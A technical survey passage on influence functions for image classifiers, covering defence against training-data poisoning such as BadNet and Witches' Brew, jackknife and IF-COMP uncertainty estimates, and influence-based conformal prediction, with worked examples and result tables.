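The share of poisoned images that a defender has to find depends on the attack. Li and colleagues had to remove nearly all the images with the frequency trigger before it stopped working. They could stop BadNet even if they missed some of its poisoned images, though they cite earlier work in which removing a random half wasn't enough. Removing a fifth of the poisoned images was enough to stop Witches' Brew, but only if they were the right ones. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't tell which case applies, so the only safe check is to retrain the model and test it again, preferably on several images that it used to get wrong.

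The harm from removing clean images by mistake depends partly on which images they are. On CIFAR-10, removing the images that Delta-Influence flagged for Witches' Brew left an accuracy of 91.0%, compared with 92.2% after removing only poisoned images. This 1.2-point loss could be concentrated in one class, because the clean images most likely to be flagged are those that support the wrong label, and many of them probably belong to that label's class. If the whole loss fell on one of the ten classes, accuracy on that class would drop by 12 points.

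How precise the list must be also depends on the removal method. In Li and colleagues' tests, retraining from scratch worked well even when the list included false alarms, and so did a faster method that updates the existing model. SCRUB, which raises the loss on the flagged images, worked with Delta-Influence's lists but slightly reduced accuracy. With the longer lists from EK-FAC and activation clustering, it damaged the model so badly that the model performed like an untrained one. A company that can't afford to retrain a large model therefore needs more precise influence scores.

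Checking the flagged images by hand can make up for low precision when the labels are wrong, because a person can spot a cat labelled "truck". This works for accidental label errors and for BadNet and the frequency trigger, which change the labels. At ten seconds an image, checking the 3,760 images flagged for the frequency trigger would take about ten hours. Checking by hand is less useful against a clean-label attack, because a reviewer would probably approve most of the poisoned images, as the professional annotators did.

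## Can influence functions tell when a prediction is uncertain?

How far to trust a prediction depends partly on how much it would change if the model were trained on a different sample of images. We can't collect a second ImageNet to test this, but we can get a rough idea by removing images from the existing one and retraining. Jaeckel's infinitesimal jackknife estimates the effect of removing images without retraining.

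### The jackknife, with and without retraining

The ordinary jackknife combines its n refits, each without one training example, into a variance estimate:

variance = (n − 1)/n × Σᵢ (fit without example i − average of these fits)².

For the values 1, 2, 3 and 10, the four refitted means are 5, 4.67, 4.33 and 2. Their squared distances from their average, 4, are 1, 0.44, 0.11 and 4, which add up to 5.56. Three quarters of that is 4.167.

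The infinitesimal jackknife replaces each refit with the move that the influence formula predicts, and adds up the squares:

variance = Σᵢ (predicted move when example i is removed)².

The predicted moves are 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and −1.5, so the estimated variance is the sum of their squares, 0.5625 + 0.25 + 0.0625 + 2.25 = 3.125. For a mean, this estimate is always too small by a factor of (n − 1)/n, which is ¾ here but almost 1 for 50,000 images.

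For a network, the predicted change in the output f(x) is (1/n) ∇f(x) · H⁻¹∇L(zᵢ). Squaring removes the signs, so only the sizes of the scores matter. If every score is twice as large as it should be, the error bar is also twice as wide as it should be. A few large scores can also dominate the result. In the example, 72% of the variance comes from the 10.

### What the jackknife misses

The jackknife measures epistemic uncertainty, which more training data would reduce, but not aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. With a million values as spread out as these four, the standard error of the mean would be about 0.004, but a new value would still typically lie about 4 away from the mean. Similarly, a handwritten digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 stays ambiguous no matter how many digits the classifier was trained on.

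The scores also come from one trained network, so they don't capture differences between training runs. They can't reveal mistakes that the whole training set shares, such as a disease that every doctor missed.

The jackknife can miss uncertainty on unfamiliar images. Suppose a classifier has a weight for snow, but no training photograph contains any. Removing photographs never changes this weight, so the jackknife assigns it no uncertainty, even though the data did not determine its value. Adding a snowy photograph to the training set could change the weight a lot. Some newer methods therefore estimate the effect of adding the test image instead of removing training images.

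### Intervals from higher-order influence

A useful error bar for a predicted number has to cover both kinds of uncertainty. The classic jackknife interval accounts for noise by using each model's error on the example left out of its training data. In the four-number example, these errors are 4, 2.67, 1.33 and 8. With so few values, an 80% interval uses the largest, which gives 4 ± 8, or −4 to 12. For a network, this interval has the same width for every input, so it can't show which predictions are less certain.

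*Discriminative Jackknife* (Alaa and van der Schaar, 2020) also accounts for how each removal changes the prediction itself. It takes each leave-one-out model's prediction, adds and subtracts that model's error on the example it was trained without, and builds the interval from the resulting upper and lower ends. In the example, the lower ends are 1, 2, 3 and −6 and the upper ends are 9, 7.33, 5.67 and 10, so the 80% interval is −6 to 10. For a network, the interval is wider for inputs whose prediction depends heavily on individual training examples.

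To avoid retraining, they estimate each leave-one-out model with higher-order influence functions, which add further terms to the usual first-order formula. When the 10 is removed, these terms change the estimated mean by −1.5, −0.375, −0.094 and so on, which add up to the true change of −2. The estimated error on the 10 is 7.5 with one term and 7.875 with two, while the true error is 8. Using only one or two terms therefore makes the interval too narrow in this example.

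Alaa and van der Schaar prove that, when all of the infinitely many terms are used, an interval with a target coverage of 1 − α contains the true value with probability at least 1 − 2α. For a nominal 90% interval, the guaranteed probability is therefore only 80%. Their practical version uses two terms and has no guarantee. The second term matters because, on artificial data, intervals computed with only one term had the same width everywhere.

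In tests on four small tabular datasets, using networks with 100 hidden units, the 90% intervals contained 94% to 99.8% of the true values. Intervals from deep ensembles, which train several networks and measure how much they disagree, contained at most 24%, mostly because they left out noise. The ensembles identified the predictions with the largest errors better on one dataset, worse on two and equally well on the fourth.

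The method has to estimate a separate model for each training example, and Alaa and van der Schaar say it is limited to relatively small networks or datasets. They didn't test it on images.

### How easily could the network learn each label?

*Measuring Stochastic Data Complexity with Boltzmann Influence Functions* (Ng, Grosse and Ghassemi, 2024) introduced IF-COMP, which estimates the effect of adding the test image to the training set. Suppose someone adds the image labelled "cat", retrains the network and records the new probability of "cat", then does the same with "dog" and every other label. If the network can learn any label equally easily, the training data provide little evidence about this image's label. Dividing each recorded probability by the sum of all of them gives a more cautious prediction.

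Real retraining doesn't work for this, because a large network can memorise anything. When Ng and colleagues retrained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with one extra image, it learned every label they tried with a probability close to 1. They therefore require the network to stay close to its old predictions and parameters, as in the proximal Bregman response function. Influence functions approximate the result of this restricted training, which gives

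new p(y) = p(y) × [1 + (α/n) S(y)] / [1 + (α/n) Σₖ p(k) S(k)].

Here p(y) is the original probability of label y, S(y) is the self-influence that the test image would have with that label, and α sets how much the added image counts. With α = 0, the prediction doesn't change.

Take a cat-or-dog classifier that trains only its last layer and gives a photograph a 90% probability of "cat". The self-influence is then 0.1² × (x · H⁻¹x) for "cat" and 0.9² × (x · H⁻¹x) for "dog", where x is the photograph's features. Write a for (α/n)(x · H⁻¹x), which is large when the features are unusual:

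| a | New probability of "cat" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 89% |
| 1 | 83% |
| 10 | 52% |
| 20 | 39% |

The classifier's confidence stays high for a familiar photograph and drops for an unusual one. The linear approximation breaks down in the last row, where it gives "dog" a probability of 1.72 before the division and the predicted label flips. Ng and colleagues found that large values of α slightly reduced accuracy.

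Temperature is the number that divides the network's outputs before they become probabilities, so a higher temperature makes the probabilities less extreme. An overconfident network can hardly learn an unlikely label while staying close to its old predictions, and raising the temperature makes this easier. The right setting varies widely with the task and dataset. Ng and colleagues used 1.5 to calibrate predictions on CIFAR-10. To detect unusual images, they used the equivalent of 1,000 on CIFAR-10 and 1 on CIFAR-100, and they chose these settings with held-out data.

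To check the approximation, they ran the restricted training for 60 images, once with each of the ten labels, for 600 runs in total. On CIFAR-10 images, the estimated and actual results had a Pearson correlation of 0.93. The correlation was much lower for MNIST digits, which look very different from the photographs the network was trained on.

#### Calibration

A network is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The usual measure of calibration error groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Ng and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on pictures with 19 kinds of damage, such as pixelation, at five levels of severity.

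At the three most severe levels, IF-COMP had a lower calibration error than every other method, including an ensemble of 30 networks. Only the ensemble did better at the second-mildest level, and all the methods were similar at the mildest. IF-COMP's results are impressive for a method that uses one trained network, although the researchers had tuned its settings on other damaged pictures.

#### Images unlike the training data

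An out-of-distribution image comes from a different source than the training data, such as a house number shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles. To detect such images, IF-COMP averages the self-influence over the possible labels, weighted by their probabilities. These are the AUCs for telling them apart from ordinary test images, where "near" means that they look somewhat like the training data:

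| Score | MNIST near | MNIST far | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted probability | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Distance to nearest training images | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Gradient size | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| IF-COMP | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

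IF-COMP beat all 20 other methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but was only average on CIFAR-100. Gradient size alone did poorly, so the inverse Hessian probably contributes a lot. Comparing an image's features with those of the nearest training images works almost as well as IF-COMP on CIFAR-10 and needs no gradients.

#### Wrong labels

For training images, Ng and colleagues add the loss on the given label to the same measure of how easily the network could learn other labels. The loss finds wrong labels early in training, and the second part finds them after the network has memorised them. These are the AUCs for a ResNet-18:

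| Wrong labels | CIFAR-10: self-influence | CIFAR-10: IF-COMP | CIFAR-100: self-influence | CIFAR-100: IF-COMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made by people | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Simulated, depending on the image | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 30% changed to a similar class | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| 60% changed at random | 0.43 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.95 |

The gains are largest where self-influence fails. Oddly, all five methods compared performed almost exactly at chance on human errors in CIFAR-100. Similar scores helped Yang and colleagues clean a dataset with the same kind of human labels, so the cause may be the test data rather than the methods.

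### Conformal prediction without retraining

Conformal prediction gives a set of labels, or an interval when the model predicts a number, that contains the truth at a chosen rate. In the split version, an engineer holds back some labelled images and records the model's loss on each one's true label. For a 90% target, the engineer chooses a cut-off that about 90% of these losses fall below. The set for a new image then includes every label whose loss is below the cut-off. This works with any model but leaves fewer images for training.

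Full conformal prediction uses all the data for both jobs. It adds the new example with a candidate label, retrains, and keeps the label unless the new example fits unusually badly compared with the others. In the four-number example, it adds a fifth value y, computes the new mean and keeps y unless it lies further from the mean than any of the other four. If all five values come from the same source, each is equally likely to be the furthest, so this excludes the true value at most one time in five. The resulting interval, −6 to 10, is the same as the discriminative jackknife's, but full conformal prediction guarantees 80% coverage instead of 60%.

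Retraining makes this impractical for neural networks. With 50,000 training images and ten labels, the version that also leaves out each example in turn takes about 500,000 training runs for one new image. Abad, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction at Scale via Influence Functions*, train the model once and use influence functions to estimate the effect of adding the new example and leaving out each old one. On an artificial dataset with 1,000 training examples, this cut the computing time from about five days to under an hour. For convex models, they prove under some further assumptions that the error in the scores shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of training examples.

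Abad and colleagues also tested small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the prediction sets contained an average of 4.9 of the ten labels across coverage targets from 80% to 100%, compared with 5.1 for split conformal prediction, a difference that could be chance. For a three-layer network the averages were 6.1 and 6.6, a statistically significant difference. When the target error rate was 20%, the observed rates were within three percentage points of it. But they used only 100 test images, so chance alone could shift an observed rate by about four points in either direction.

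#### Predicting numbers and bounding boxes

Regression has infinitely many candidate values. In *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction for Neural Network Regression with Gauss-Newton Influence*, Tailor, Correia and colleagues (2025) treat the network as linear around its trained parameters. Each error then changes linearly with the candidate value, so the ends of the interval can be calculated directly.

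Their formula also corrects for the curvature that the new example adds. In the four-number example, adding y moves the mean by (y − 4)/5, but the usual first-order formula predicts (y − 4)/4, which gives an interval of −8 to 10. The corrected formula divides the predicted move by 1 + ¼, which gives exactly −6 to 10.

The image test used 3,686 photographs of cats and dogs, 80% of them for training. A VGG-19 network predicted the four coordinates of a box around the animal's face, and the influence calculation covered only the last layer. With a 90% target, these were the results:

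| Method | Size of the region (split conformal = 1) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 1.00 | 91.8% |
| Laplace approximation | 0.81 | 94.5% |
| Gauss-Newton influence, all data | 0.52 | 94.1% |
| Gauss-Newton influence, split data | 0.40 | 91.3% |

The regions have four dimensions, so a region 0.52 times the size has sides only about 15% shorter. The method in the last row trains the network on one part of the data, then fits its linear version and applies full conformal prediction to the other part. The calculation is exact for the linear version, which restores the guarantee.

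Without the split, coverage can fall short on larger datasets. On a table of protein measurements with 45,730 rows, the 90% intervals contained 87.5% of the true values. Split conformal prediction reached 89.8%, but its intervals were 27% wider.

#### Full conformal prediction on ImageNet

*Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu, 2026) extends full conformal prediction to ImageNet's 1,000 classes without influence functions. The method uses fixed features from CLIP's vision transformer and a linear classifier based on each class's average features and the spread around them. A short formula updates the classifier directly for each new image. To save more time, the method first rules out unlikely labels using CLIP's predictions. This step takes up half a percentage point of the allowed error rate.

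Retraining the classifier by gradient descent for every candidate label would take about 500 seconds per image. The update formula takes 0.33 seconds, or 0.03 seconds after ruling out the unlikely labels. They drew 16,000 labelled images at random, repeated the test 50 times, and got these average results:

| Method | 90% target: labels per set | 90% target: sets with one label | 95% target: labels per set | 95% target: sets with one label |
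|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's own predictions, calibrated | 2.8 | 29% | 5.5 | 15% |
| Split conformal | 2.3 | 37% | 4.2 | 20% |
| Full conformal | 2.5 | 47% | 5.7 | 28% |

Full conformal prediction gave more single-label answers than split conformal prediction, but its sets for difficult images were so large that its average set size was larger. Its coverage was steadier. With the 90% target, all 50 draws reached at least 89.5% coverage, compared with 85% of the draws for split conformal prediction.

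This result weakens the case for influence functions in the setting where they are most accurate. If a hospital trains a simple classifier on fixed CLIP features, it may be able to directly compute the effect of adding an image instead of estimating it.

### Does the coverage guarantee survive?

The coverage guarantee generally doesn't hold when influence functions approximate the calculation. Its proof requires the calculation to treat the new example exactly like the old ones, but an influence function starts from a model trained only on the old examples and approximates the effect of adding the new one. Abad and colleagues and Tailor and colleagues both say that they can't guarantee coverage, though it was usually close to the target in their tests.

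The fast classifier on CLIP features has a similar problem, because it sets one of its stabilising terms from the old images alone. A slower version that recomputed everything gave almost the same coverage, so the shortcut seems harmless. With only four images per class, however, both versions had about 88% coverage, below the 90% target. In theory the slower version should have met the target, and Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu don't explain why it didn't.

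A coverage guarantee is possible if the error in each score has a known upper limit. Razafindrakoto, Celisse and Lacaille (2026), in *Approximate full-conformal prediction in an RKHS*, keep any candidate value that errors within these limits could have excluded. The resulting set contains every value that exact full conformal prediction would include, so its coverage is at least as high. They derive such limits for kernel methods, which are convex. Nobody seems to have useful limits for deep networks. Deng and colleagues' error estimates can rank scores by reliability, but they aren't upper limits.

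Even an exact coverage guarantee holds only on average, and only for images from the same source as the training data. A 90% guarantee can still mean 95% coverage for common breeds and 50% for a rare one.

### Ensembles, Laplace and split conformal prediction

The Laplace approximation uses almost the same quantities as an influence function. It treats the parameters as uncertain, with more uncertainty in directions where the loss is flat, and gives an output a variance of (1/n) ∇f(x) · H⁻¹∇f(x). The size of the error bar depends on the noise variance implied by the loss. In the four-number example, half the squared error implies a noise variance of 1, so the Laplace variance of the mean is ¼, far below the infinitesimal jackknife's 3.125. Using the actual average squared error, 12.5, as the noise variance gives 12.5/4 = 3.125, which matches the jackknife.

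| Method | Extra work | Coverage guarantee | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Several full training runs | No | Computing time |
| Laplace approximation | One approximate Hessian | No | Relies on assumptions about noise |
| Split conformal | One pass over held-out images | Yes, on average | Fewer training images |
| IF-COMP | One approximate Hessian, then one gradient per label for each new image | No | Settings need held-out data |
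| Full conformal with influence | An inverse Hessian and a gradient for every training image | Not in general | Tested only on small networks or last layers |

IF-COMP took 0.016 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 0.19 seconds on CIFAR-100, which has more labels, because it needs a gradient for each label. At that rate, ImageNet's 1,000 classes would take about two seconds per image, and longer with full-size photographs. An ensemble takes much longer to train, but its uncertainty estimate also reflects the differences between training runs.

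Split conformal prediction is hard to beat on large datasets, because holding back 10,000 of ImageNet's 1.2 million training images should barely affect accuracy. With small datasets the loss can be serious: in the cat and dog experiment, holding back a quarter of the training photographs raised the share of badly placed boxes from 20.1% to 27.5%. Influence-based methods are therefore most attractive for models fine-tuned on a few thousand images. There seem to be no tests of these methods on full ImageNet or on a vision transformer.

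### How accurate the scores need to be

To flag unusual images for a person to check, the scores only need to rank the test images correctly.

Probabilities and intervals are accurate only if the sizes of the scores are right, as well as their ranking. In the cat-or-dog table, doubling the self-influence of the photograph with a = 10 lowers the probability of "cat" from 52% to 39%. A correct ranking can show that one prediction is less certain than another, but not whether a prediction's interval should be 2 or 20 units wide.

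Held-out data can correct uncertainty estimates that are consistently too large or too small. An engineer divides the size of each held-out error by the model's estimated uncertainty for that image, finds the cut-off that 90% of these ratios fall at or below, and multiplies the estimated uncertainty of each new prediction by this cut-off to set its interval. If every estimate is twice too large, the cut-off is half as large and the intervals don't change. This is split conformal prediction with a different score, so its guarantee holds even if the uncertainty estimates are poor.

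Tailor and colleagues tested a version of this with Gauss-Newton influence. It kept the guarantee and gave modest gains. On the protein data, coverage was 89.8%, and the intervals were 5% narrower than those of plain split conformal prediction. On the cat and dog photographs, the regions were 8% smaller.

One cut-off can't correct errors that vary between images. Suppose the estimates are right for common breeds but half as large as they should be for rare ones. Calibration will give the right coverage on average, but the intervals will be too wide for common breeds and too narrow for rare ones.

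A correction may also stop working when the images change. In Ng and colleagues' tests, the best value of α was small for clean images and larger for badly damaged ones, so a value chosen on clean images would leave the network overconfident on damaged ones. A hospital that calibrates its model on scans from one machine should recheck the calibration when it buys another.
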